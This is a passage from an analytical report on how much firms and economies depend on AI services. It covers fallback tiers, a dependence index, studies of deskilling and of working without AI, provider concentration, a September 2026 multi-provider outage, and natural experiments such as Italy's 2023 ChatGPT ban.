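One of Shelby's cases is a chatbot that answers customers' first questions at a financial firm. Its criticality is high, but the firm still has a contact centre with enough staff to take over, so the chatbot belongs in Tier 2. Shelby gives no figures, so suppose that customers send 10,000 queries a day, of which the chatbot settles 6,000 and staff settle 4,000. With overtime and people borrowed from other departments, staff could settle 8,000. The firm tolerates waits of up to one working day. Without the chatbot, the backlog grows by 2,000 a day and reaches 8,000, a full day's work, after four days. Scenario B lasts three days, so the firm would stay within its tolerance.

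Now suppose the firm has cut contact centre staff to save money, and those who remain can settle at most 5,000 queries a day. By the first evening, the backlog would equal a full day's work, and the firm would breach its tolerance on the second day. The chatbot would now belong in Tier 1, even though it hasn't changed. Shelby sees the temptation to cut staff in this way as the main resilience risk in the case.

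A component's tier also depends on the kind of shutdown, so an analyst has to repeat the classification for each scenario. Even the larger contact centre would fall behind if the chatbot never came back, unless the firm hired more people. A component that relied on switching to a rival's model would be irreducible in scenario B, unless the firm could run an open-weight model itself.

Shelby's strictest rule is that a fallback counts only if it has staff who are still competent to work without the AI and who practise doing so. If the manual process exists only on paper, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the component as irreducible. Shelby also wants firms to set limits on both wrong answers and downtime, because an AI system can keep responding while its answers get worse. Human fallbacks need the same check. If tired staff settle 8,000 queries but get 1,000 wrong, only 7,000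 should count.

### A simple index of dependence

The matrix shows a firm where to look first, but it doesn't add up to a figure for the whole firm, and Shelby leaves a numerical score for substitutability to future work. The formula for dependence from the survey data can supply one if the analyst applies it to a firm's activities:

D = sum of w × a × l over all activities

Here w is the activity's share of the firm's output, a is the share of the activity done with AI, and l is again the loss rate. The invented figures below are for an accounting firm that loses generative AI for three days.

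| Activity | Share of output (w) | Done with AI (a) | Lost after fallback (l) | Use (w × a) | Dependence (w × a × l) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing advisory reports | 30% | 80% | 5% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Preparing tax returns | 50% | 40% | 25% | 20% | 5.0% |
| Extracting figures from clients' documents | 20% | 30% | 90% | 6% | 5.4% |
| Whole firm | 100% | | | 50% | 11.6% |

The firm uses AI most for writing reports and least for extracting data from documents, but the order is reversed when these tasks are ranked by how much the firm depends on AI for them. The accountants can still write reports themselves, though more slowly, but the firm no longer employs anyone to type in figures from receipts.

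The 11.6% is too low if some activities depend on others. Losing AI cuts document extraction by 27% (30% × 90%). If nobody can prepare a tax return without the extracted figures, tax returns also fall by 27% instead of the 10% in the table, and the firm's total loss rises to about 20%. An analyst should check which activities depend on others before adding up the rows.

The loss rate is usually the least certain of the three numbers. If the rate for tax returns were 10% or 40% instead of 25%, the firm's total would be 8.6% or 14.6%, so a range is better than a single figure. The loss rate also varies with the season, since three days without AI would hurt an accounting firm far more just before a filing deadline than in a quiet month.

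### Whether people still have the skills

When the fallback is people, l depends partly on whether they can still do the work as well as they once did. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that they compared only procedures done without AI, from the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a relative fall of about a fifth.

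The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and Zhou thinks some bias probably remains even though the researchers adjusted for this. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

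A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. Their patients had changed by the last phase, however, and after adjustment the researchers found no lasting gain or loss.

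The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI altogether. If so, the Polish figures would be the better guide to the first days of a shutdown, and the Norwegian figures would be the better guide to a long shutdown. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is also uncertain enough to be consistent with a real fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

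Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the studies of harm from reliance on AI do not establish how large or lasting the effects are. For colonoscopy alone, it is reasonable to assume that doctors working without AI would perform as well as they did before AI, or up to a fifth worse. Colonoscopy software would stay on in all three scenarios because it is image recognition.

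For generative AI, most experiments concern people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Anthropic reports that the AI group scored 50% on a quiz afterwards and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The developers who used AI had failed to gain a skill, not lost one they already had. That failure would matter most in scenario C, as newly trained programmers gradually replaced those who had learned without AI.

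Other experiments suggest that using AI can improve unaided performance. Fan's review of the trials, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), includes one with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by a modest 0.27 standard deviations. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. Fan concludes that no trial so far supports a claim in either direction about the whole population, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) likewise finds that the recent experiments do not establish lasting skill loss.

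An analyst therefore has no good reason to deduct the same amount for lost skill in every occupation. Judging people's skill by their work with AI would also be a mistake. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people's scores while using AI overestimated how well they did afterwards without it.

### Whether people are willing to work without AI

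A fallback also fails if people who could do the work put it off until the AI returns. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, came across this problem while measuring something else. In early 2025 it had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. That August it began a new study in which 57 developers listed tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI.

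This time, many developers did not want to risk working without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

METR considers its results unreliable for this reason. In the raw data, developers from the original study took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges include no effect. As loss rates, these figures mean that the two groups would finish 18% and 4% fewer tasks in the same hours without AI. The true loss is probably greater, because the tasks on which AI helps most were missing from the study. For a task that takes two hours with AI and twenty without, the loss would be 90%, although METR warns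 that developers' estimates of their own speedup can be quite wrong.

The refusals are weak evidence of dependence. Developers who chose not to work without AI while it was available may still be able to do so in a shutdown, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some of them off. But the episode suggests that in a short shutdown many people would wait rather than use their fallback, especially if they expected the AI back within days. It also reveals a flaw in any study that relies on volunteers to work without AI, since the most dependent people are the least likely to volunteer.

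### Moving to another AI system

In scenario A, where only one provider's newest models disappear, most users would switch to another model, and l would depend on how much of their set-up they could take with them. A firm that uses a chatbot to edit letters can change providers in an afternoon, but one that uses AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, has usually built much more around them. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) lists what accumulates: workflows, connections to data and tools, permissions, tests, rules for handling exceptions, records of past tasks and stored memory.

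Common technical standards let one system read another's requests, but Xie points out that they do not transfer the user's permission to move stored memory or show that the agent will work as well in its new setting. A record of successful tasks may not predict how the agent will perform once the underlying model has changed. Even if the firm transfers every file, it has to test the agent again before trusting it with customers' money. Xie's paper is a theoretical model and does not measure how long the transfer and retesting take.

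It also explains why platforms may keep switching difficult. Once a developer has invested in a platform, the owner can raise fees, and the developer's best protection is being able to leave. Making it easier to leave encourages developers to invest but weakens the owner's hold over them, so an owner may allow less portability than would be good for everyone. Xie finds that an owner may also allow too much portability when moving creates large security or duplication costs.

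Shelby recommends placing a layer of software between a firm's applications and the model, so that the firm can replace the model without rewriting everything else. The firm should also avoid features that only one provider offers, at least where it may need to switch providers. It should keep its own copies of instructions and task records, because the provider might not be able to return them in a shutdown without notice. A firm can test these preparations by sending a day's real work to its second-choice model and counting the errors and the hours of repair.

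### Why dependence questionnaires measure something else

Psychologists have developed several questionnaires that score people's dependence on language models. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them on 386 people in Spain. The questionnaire has twelve statements, six about using the model for tasks and decisions and six about treating it as a companion. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

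The statements are mostly about feelings and habits. One is "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions", and another is about losing track of time while using the model. A third is about turning to the model for decisions "even when I can make them myself with some effort". Agreeing with the third statement raises a person's dependence score, even though it means they can make the decisions without the model.

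The answers are consistent with one another, so the questionnaire measures something reliably. But nobody compared the scores with how much work people completed without AI. The researchers also recruited only people who used a model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one, so their average scores can't be generalized to the wider population. Five other questionnaires that Tran and colleagues review draw largely on addiction research, with questions on preoccupation, loss of control and withdrawal. An anxious employee with good colleagues might score high on any of them even if a shutdown would cost the firm nothing because of that person's reliance on AI. A relaxed manager at Kestrel, the imaginary insurer with no claims handlers left, might score low.

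Surveys with open-ended questions have similar limits. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model Use*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners and found mainly what they call functional dependence, meaning that people have made AI part of their routine because it is useful. That is closer to a measure of how people use AI than of how much output they would lose without it. A more useful survey would ask people which of today's tasks they could finish if the AI were shut off now, how they would do them and how long they would take.

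### Drills without AI

The most direct test is to switch the AI off without warning and count what people still produce. Suppose Harbour, the imaginary insurer that kept its claims handlers, blocks its AI one morning and settles 700 claims instead of the usual 1,000. The 30% drop is its dependence on AI, and dividing that by AI's share of the work gives l. This requires no assumptions about skill, willingness or spare staff, because the drill tests them all together. It also takes place in people's real jobs, like a diary study of workers going without language models.

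*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes online experiments that were in effect small drills of this kind. In one experiment, some people solved twelve fraction problems with an AI assistant available. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave them three more problems to solve alone. They solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked without AI throughout, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

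The gap was partly an artefact of how the researchers screened participants. They had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that check by copying answers. A second experiment removed this bias by testing people beforehand, and the gap shrank to six points, 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The people who had mostly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, though they had chosen to use the AI that way. Participants lost no pay by giving up, so employees might try harder.

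Even so, the experiments give a firm a reason to run a drill instead of observing employees who don't use AI. Liu and colleagues found that people who lost AI after only 10 to 15 minutes of use did worse than people who had never had it. A firm that judges by its non-users may therefore overestimate how well its AI users would work without it.

A drill in which people work without AI should cover a whole team, because one person without AI can ask a colleague who still has it. The firm should pick the days at random and block personal AI accounts as far as it can. It should count errors as well as output, and keep counting after access is restored to see how much of the lost work people make up. If it also runs some drills with a week's notice, it can compare them with the unannounced ones to see how much a warning helps.

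A one-day drill is rarely enough to measure how much output a team loses without AI. If the team's output normally varies by about 10% from day to day, a 5% loss looks the same as an ordinary bad day. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of drills, so 25 independent team-days would reduce it to about 2%. The firm also has to repeat the exercise from time to time, because its ability to do the work without AI can fall as people leave or get out of practice.

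Hospitals and other critical services cannot risk a surprise loss of AI during live work. They can instead test in simulations, or have a second team standing by with the AI on. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" sessions so that doctors keep their independent judgement. Planned sessions like these help staff stay able to work without AI, but they reveal less about a shutdown without notice.

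Drills at single firms will still tend to underestimate the loss in scenario B. During a drill, a firm can hire temporary staff or pass work to a contractor who still has AI. In a real shutdown, its competitors would be trying to hire the same staff, and the contractor would have lost AI too.

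## Measuring how concentrated the providers are

A contractor loses AI at the same moment as its client if both buy from the same provider, or from two providers that rely on the same data centre. When a provider with share s of a country's AI market disappears, its rivals need s/(1 − s) more capacity than they already use to take over its customers. If a hundred companies each supplied 1% of the market, losing one would hardly matter, because the others would need only about 1% more capacity. The increase is 10% for a provider with 9% of the market and 122% for one with 55%.

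Insurers worry about concentration because one failure can bring claims from many customers at once. A government planning a shutdown might welcome it, since orders to three or four companies would shut off most of the AI in use.

### Calculating the index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. Because the shares are squared, small firms barely affect the index, which is useful because surveys often leave them out.

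The most recent shares come from *2026* (2026), a report on business spending on AI by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, based on a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers. They are shares of spending on APIs, the interfaces through which a company's software calls a language model. According to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55% in a year and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

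| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40² = 1,600 | 55² = 3,025 |
| OpenAI | 27² = 729 | 31² = 961 |
| Google | 21² = 441 | 9² = 81 |
| Sum of the three | 2,770 | 4,067 |
| Most that all other firms could add | 12² = 144 | 5² = 25 |
| HHI | 2,770 to 2,914 | 4,067 to 4,092 |

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. By that measure, the market went from the equivalent of about three and a half firms to two and a half.

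The market shares are much less certain than the index calculation. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gave OpenAI about 56% of large companies' spending on models, while Menlo gave it 27% at around the same time. The two surveys asked different companies about different kinds of spending, and each of these venture capital firms has invested in the company it ranks first. The market is highly concentrated either way, because a 56% share alone adds 3,136 to the index. But the surveys differ on which provider's withdrawal would hurt most.

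The series also has a break, because in mid-2025 Menlo Ventures (2025) measured shares of usage instead of spending. The shares of its five named firms (32%, 25%, 20%, 9% and 1%) give an HHI of 2,131, and joining that figure to the later ones would exaggerate the rise.

In scenario A, one provider loses its newest models. Anthropic's 55% is an upper limit on the share of API spending affected, because its older models remain available. In scenario B, every commercial provider shuts down, so the amount of AI lost does not depend on the HHI.

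### Firms that pay several vendors

Ramp found that 43.8% of its US business customers paid Anthropic in August 2026 and 39.8% paid OpenAI. A firm that pays both companies counts in both percentages, so they can't be used as market shares in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If every firm paid both, the two rates would be 100% and the index would be 20,000, twice the score of a monopoly.

The two rates add up to 83.6%, but only about 56% of Ramp's customers paid for any AI, so at least 28% must have paid both companies. That is half of all those that paid for AI. In a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large firms that a16z cites, around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least 40% used both.

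The heaviest users of AI normally buy from two vendors. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) covers firms that use model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models through one account. In June the median firm in this group paid $248 per employee for AI, compared with $10.59 for the median firm among all those that paid for AI. In the group, 93.2% of firms were Anthropic customers, 85.8% were OpenAI customers and 3.6% used neither, so 82.6% must have used both.

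A contract with a second vendor does not by itself give a firm a working backup. The marketing team may use one vendor and the programmers the other, and nobody may have tested either model on the other team's work. The second vendor may also lack spare capacity. Providers ration heavy users, and Anthropic doubled one of its main usage limits when it gained new computing capacity, which suggests that hardware had been the constraint. If the first vendor failed, a firm that normally sends 10% of its work to the second would need ten times as much service from it, at the same time as thousands of other firms. The two vendors may also depend on the same supplier.

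### Shared suppliers below the model

An AI service needs a model, a cloud or data centre to run it, chips in the data centre, and a network to connect it to users. An analyst should measure concentration separately at each layer, because a market can look safer at one than at another. Suppose three imaginary model providers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, rent from two clouds.

| Provider | Share of AI use | Part that runs on cloud X | Part that runs on cloud Y |
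|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Birch | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Cedar | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 75% | 25% |

The HHI is 3,800 for the models and 6,250 for the clouds. No model provider has more than half the market, but a failure of cloud X would remove three quarters of the service. Customers who moved from Birch to Cedar as a precaution would gain nothing. The largest share that depends on any one supplier, here 75%, is probably more useful than either index for estimating the cost of a failure.

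Real providers overlap in the same way. Anthropic rents all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. It also has agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and runs its models on three kinds of chips. This spread makes a total failure less likely, but it makes Anthropic depend on competitors such as Google, which makes Gemini, and SpaceX, which makes Grok. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX also rents computing power to Google.

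A failure in the cloud layer disrupted ChatGPT for nearly seven hours on 23 July 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that an infrastructure provider had mistakenly removed network routes during routine maintenance. After the first repair, the provider's automatic defences against attack dropped more traffic. OpenAI did not name the provider, but it was probably Microsoft's cloud, Azure, because Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* mentions an Azure incident report for the western US with the same date. Outsiders often have to infer such dependencies this way, after a failure.

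Concentration among chip makers matters little over three days, because the chips already in data centres would keep running if deliveries stopped. It matters when a large provider stays off for months and its rivals need new hardware to take on its customers. Network failures affect users sooner. Companies such as Cloudflare filter and carry web traffic for many AI services, and when one fails, users cannot reach models that are still running normally.

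Published market shares for cloud companies don't provide the missing data, because they cover every kind of computing and don't show which cloud runs which model. To calculate a figure like the 75%, an analyst would need each provider's breakdown by data centre, and the providers keep most of that confidential.

### The outage of 3 September 2026

On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed within a few hours of each other. The times below are in UTC, four hours ahead of New York. The times for Claude and ChatGPT come from copies of the companies' status logs in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). For Grok, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the start time from xAI's status page, and Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping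 Outages* (2026) gives a duration of 3 hours and 37 minutes.

| Service | Start | End | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:58 | 16:55 | A routing error |

According to these logs, all three services had problems at once for 78 minutes. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives slightly different times for ChatGPT, with the routing error lasting from 14:43 to 15:17 and OpenAI's status page recording a second period of errors later.

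Many models and services still worked. Among Claude models, only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had raised error rates by 15:25. OpenAI's incident affected ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, but Notebookcheck's list of affected components does not include the API. Google did not acknowledge a Gemini failure, although about 500 users reported one on Downdetector, a site that collects such reports. Models running on people's own computers did not depend on any of these services.

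The number of complaints is a poor guide to economic loss. Downdetector received more than 35,000 US reports about ChatGPT at the peak and roughly 1,400 about Claude, a ratio of 25 to 1, yet businesses in Menlo's survey spend more on Claude's API than on OpenAI's. Complaints and spending differ because ChatGPT has a huge number of private users and because failed API calls don't generate reports on their own.

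Shared infrastructure is the most likely explanation for the problems at Claude and Grok, which began within ten minutes of each other. Anthropic rents Colossus 1, in Memphis, and SpaceX apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Claude's servers also returned "overloaded" errors, as expected if some had gone offline and the rest had to handle all the requests. But neither company has confirmed the connection. Notebookcheck points out that Anthropic had publicly blamed a cloud supplier for a different failure six days earlier, but did not do so this time.

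No public information connects ChatGPT to the Memphis site. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime on their clouds, and Cloudflare said its network was working normally, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Some users suggested that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the others. But OpenAI blamed routing, and it has published no traffic figures that would show a surge.

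Coincidence is a more plausible explanation than it sounds, though how plausible depends on what one counts. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time over 90 days, and Anthropic reports 99.4% for its Claude website. If the two failed independently, they would be down together for about 11 minutes a year (0.36% × 0.6% × 8,760 hours). The 78 minutes they were both down on 3 September equal about seven years of that expected overlap.

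However, these percentages average over many models and types of customer, so hours of partial trouble may count as minutes. OpenAI also logged 36 incidents in July and 19 in August, most of which attracted little attention. At that rate, the chance that an OpenAI incident would start while Claude and Grok were both failing was between about 7% and 13%. This second calculation is fairer because Pulsetic rated the ChatGPT incident as minor. The most plausible explanation is therefore that one failure in Memphis hit two services and OpenAI had a separate fault, which the extra traffic may have made worse.

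A company with contracts for both Claude and Grok might still have depended on a single data centre. A company that switched immediately from Claude to ChatGPT would have had a working backup for little more than an hour.

### What financial regulators measure

Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that businesses cannot judge their exposure when providers fail together without giving a clear common cause. Financial regulators have the same problem on a larger scale. Shelby reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that reliance on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure could threaten the whole financial system. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators across countries, reached similar conclusions.

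In an October 2025 report on monitoring AI, the FSB proposed indicators of how critical an outside AI service is to the firms that use it, how concentrated its suppliers are, and how easily firms could replace them. The obstacles it described include a lack of common definitions, figures that regulators cannot compare between countries, and little information about the companies that supply a bank's direct suppliers. The lack of information about these indirect suppliers makes the Memphis question hard to answer.

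The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked UK financial firms about each layer directly in a 2024 survey. The three most common suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Even if the three cloud companies were named equally often, 73% would imply an HHI of at least 1,776. The survey figures count names, so a bank's main cloud counts as much as a trial account, and they don't show which models run on which cloud. Firms also can't report what they don't know, and almost half said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because someone else had built it.

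The EU may have better data, because its Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The register records how hard each supplier would be to replace and which subcontractors support critical services. Regulators could use these registers to look for suppliers that many banks share without knowing it. However, the registers are confidential and cover only finance.

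### Open-weight models as a fallback

Open-weight models reduce dependence on any one provider, because a developer cannot withdraw files that other people have already downloaded. According to 岳's account of the Menlo report, these models' share of the tokens US businesses use rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. The two shares differ because open-weight models cost about $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models. An HHI calculated from spending therefore overstates how concentrated the work is.

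The open-weight market is also concentrated. Chinese models receive 89% of what US businesses spend on open-weight models, and one family, Moonshot AI's Kimi, receives 61%. If Moonshot shut down, its customers could keep using the current model files, so its share matters less than the same share would for a closed provider. A US order against Chinese models would be more serious, because law-abiding firms would lose most of their open-weight fallback at once.

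Most users also don't run the models themselves. The coding company Cursor built on a Chinese open-weight model but had another company, Fireworks, run it, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Of the developers who adapt models through further training, 91% relied on outside partners. In scenario B, Fireworks and similar services would close along with the big providers.

Hardware limits how many firms could run AI models in-house. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), about the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2 from 2025, takes up roughly 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. That would fill more than forty graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each, or most of the memory in a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter halves the memory needed but may reduce quality. Smaller models fit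 on a single card, and Notebookcheck recommends them as an emergency backup but notes that they do not match the large cloud models.

If businesses moved all their work to open-weight models, and each task took the same number of tokens, those models would have to handle about five times their present load. A shutdown of the closed models would leave whole data centres idle, so the chips would be available. But engineers would need time to install other models on them, and some of the chips are designs that open-weight models have never run on. Scenario B allows firms to use open-weight models on their own machines, so an official would have to decide whether a rented server counts as a firm's own machine. If it does, much of the work could return within weeks. If not, firms could use only the hardware they already own.

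## What past interruptions of AI have shown

When an AI service goes down, people switch to a fallback, wait or give up, and researchers can try to measure how much work they lose. Since 2023, a regulator's ban, an export-control order and many technical failures have interrupted AI services. Researchers can treat these interruptions as experiments because the users did not choose them. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is less reliable, since the two groups usually also differ in skill and type of work.

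The three studies of programmers use a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in output among people who lost AI and subtracts the change over the same days in a similar group who kept it. For example, if Italy banned AI and France did not, and output fell by 10% in Italy and 4% in France, the estimated effect of the ban would be a fall of 6 percentage points. The method works only if the two groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the interruption.

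### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in the country. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, on 28 April. ChatGPT was then only four months old, so the ban is a poor guide to how much people depend on today's tools. Two teams studied the ban, both using data from GitHub, and reached different conclusions.

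Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the four after it began. On an average day, 23% of users produced something, such as a batch of code. The ban had no clear effect on this share, with an estimated rise of about 3% and a margin of error from a 4% fall to a 9% rise. The only clear overall loss was that users became about a third less likely to close issues (reported bugs and requests).

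People who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving less experienced programmers code with faults they could not recognise. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. Models have improved so much since then that a ban today would be unlikely to bring the same benefit.

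In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. They counted projects started, batches of code submitted and changes proposed, and matched Italian users with similar users in the other two countries. Output in Italy was 6.4% lower during the ban, with a margin of error from about 2% to 10%. The quarter of users newest to GitHub produced 15.2% less, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Bonabi and colleagues present the 6.4% as the gain from access to ChatGPT, but they measured the loss when access was removed, which is what a shutdown estimate needs.

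The longer study attributes its disagreement with Kreitmeir and Raschky to the length of the two studies, because software takes weeks to design, write and test, and four days may be too short to see an effect. Its own weekly estimates don't support this explanation well. Output fell most in the first week of the ban, by 7.9%, the same week that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The fall then shrank to 2.9% and 0.7% before growing to 7.4% in the last week.

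The choice of measure may explain more. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person produced anything on a given day, so a programmer who submitted five batches of code instead of six would count as unaffected. But they report broadly similar results when they count actions. The studies also used different comparison countries, and the shorter study's margin of error is wide enough to include a modest fall. The results for newcomers are harder to reconcile, because one team found a gain and the other a large loss.

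Italian programmers also had ways around the ban. GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as a person types, stayed available. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, so they treat their estimates as a lower bound. Bonabi and colleagues checked for switching to Copilot by comparing projects in programming languages that it fully supported with projects in other languages. The loss was 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second, which they consider similar. A smaller loss in the first group is what one would expect if Copilot had softened the loss, but the difference could easily be chance.

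The longer study also gives rare evidence on whether people made up the lost work. In the four weeks after the ban, Italian output was back to normal but no higher. Programmers would have needed to produce roughly 6% more than normal over those weeks to recover everything they had lost, and an increase that large is outside the margin of error. Much of the loss therefore seems to have been permanent, at least on public projects, where many contributors are volunteers without deadlines. A company with customers waiting might have caught up.

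The 6.4% is an average over all the programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If, hypothetically, 30% of them had used it and nobody else was affected, the users would have lost about 21%. The overall average is more useful for a national estimate because it already combines the share of work done with AI and the loss rate. It is the a × l term in the formula for dependence.

### ChatGPT outages and share trading

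Stock exchanges record trades to a fraction of a second, so researchers can look for the effects of an outage of only a few hours. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that trading in US shares fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university, that eight major outages occurred during trading hours between February and August 2023, and that trading volume during them was roughly 10% below average. The outages lasted about two hours on average.

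The fall began only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to interpret information before trading rather than to place orders. The fall was also larger for companies with news that day and for companies with more of their stock held by institutions that trade frequently. Because of the delay, a 20-minute outage might cost almost nothing, so multiplying an hourly loss by the length of the outage would overstate the cost of short failures.

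Chong compares the 10% fall with an earlier finding that share turnover fell by 3% to 7% on the first full day of a power cut affecting 0.5% of US customers. The comparison overstates ChatGPT's importance because the 10% figure covers about two hours, while the power cut figure covers a whole day. US exchanges are open for six and a half hours, so a 10% fall for two hours removes about 3% of a day's trading. If investors placed some of their delayed orders the same afternoon, the daily loss was smaller.

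*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examines trading by retail investors, individuals who trade for themselves, during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. The outages lasted 101 minutes on average. For each of 2,340 stocks, the study compares trading in every five-minute period of an outage with the same period on the five previous trading days. Retail volume fell by 5.6% and the number of retail trades by 6.3%. The margins of error include declines from about 1% to 11%, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

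A major news event could overload ChatGPT and change trading at the same time, making it look as if the outage caused the change. However, the result hardly changes when the study excludes outages that coincided with important economic announcements. The causes of 11 of the 21 outages can be identified from OpenAI's incident reports, and all 11 were technical faults with no plausible link to the stock market. When the study shifts the date of each outage one day earlier, the fall is no longer statistically significant.

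Fewer trades are not necessarily a loss to society. In He's data, markets worked better in some respects without ChatGPT. The effective cost of trading, measured by how far the price paid was from the midpoint between the quoted buying and selling prices, fell by 4.4%, and prices were 9% less volatile. He's explanation is that ChatGPT gives many people similar answers, so they tend to buy or sell the same shares together. Cheng and colleagues also found that prices varied less during outages and that trades moved prices less, but they interpret this as a loss of trading based on information that prices do not yet reflect. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also points to a loss, since its outage data suggest that prices adjusted to information more slowly.

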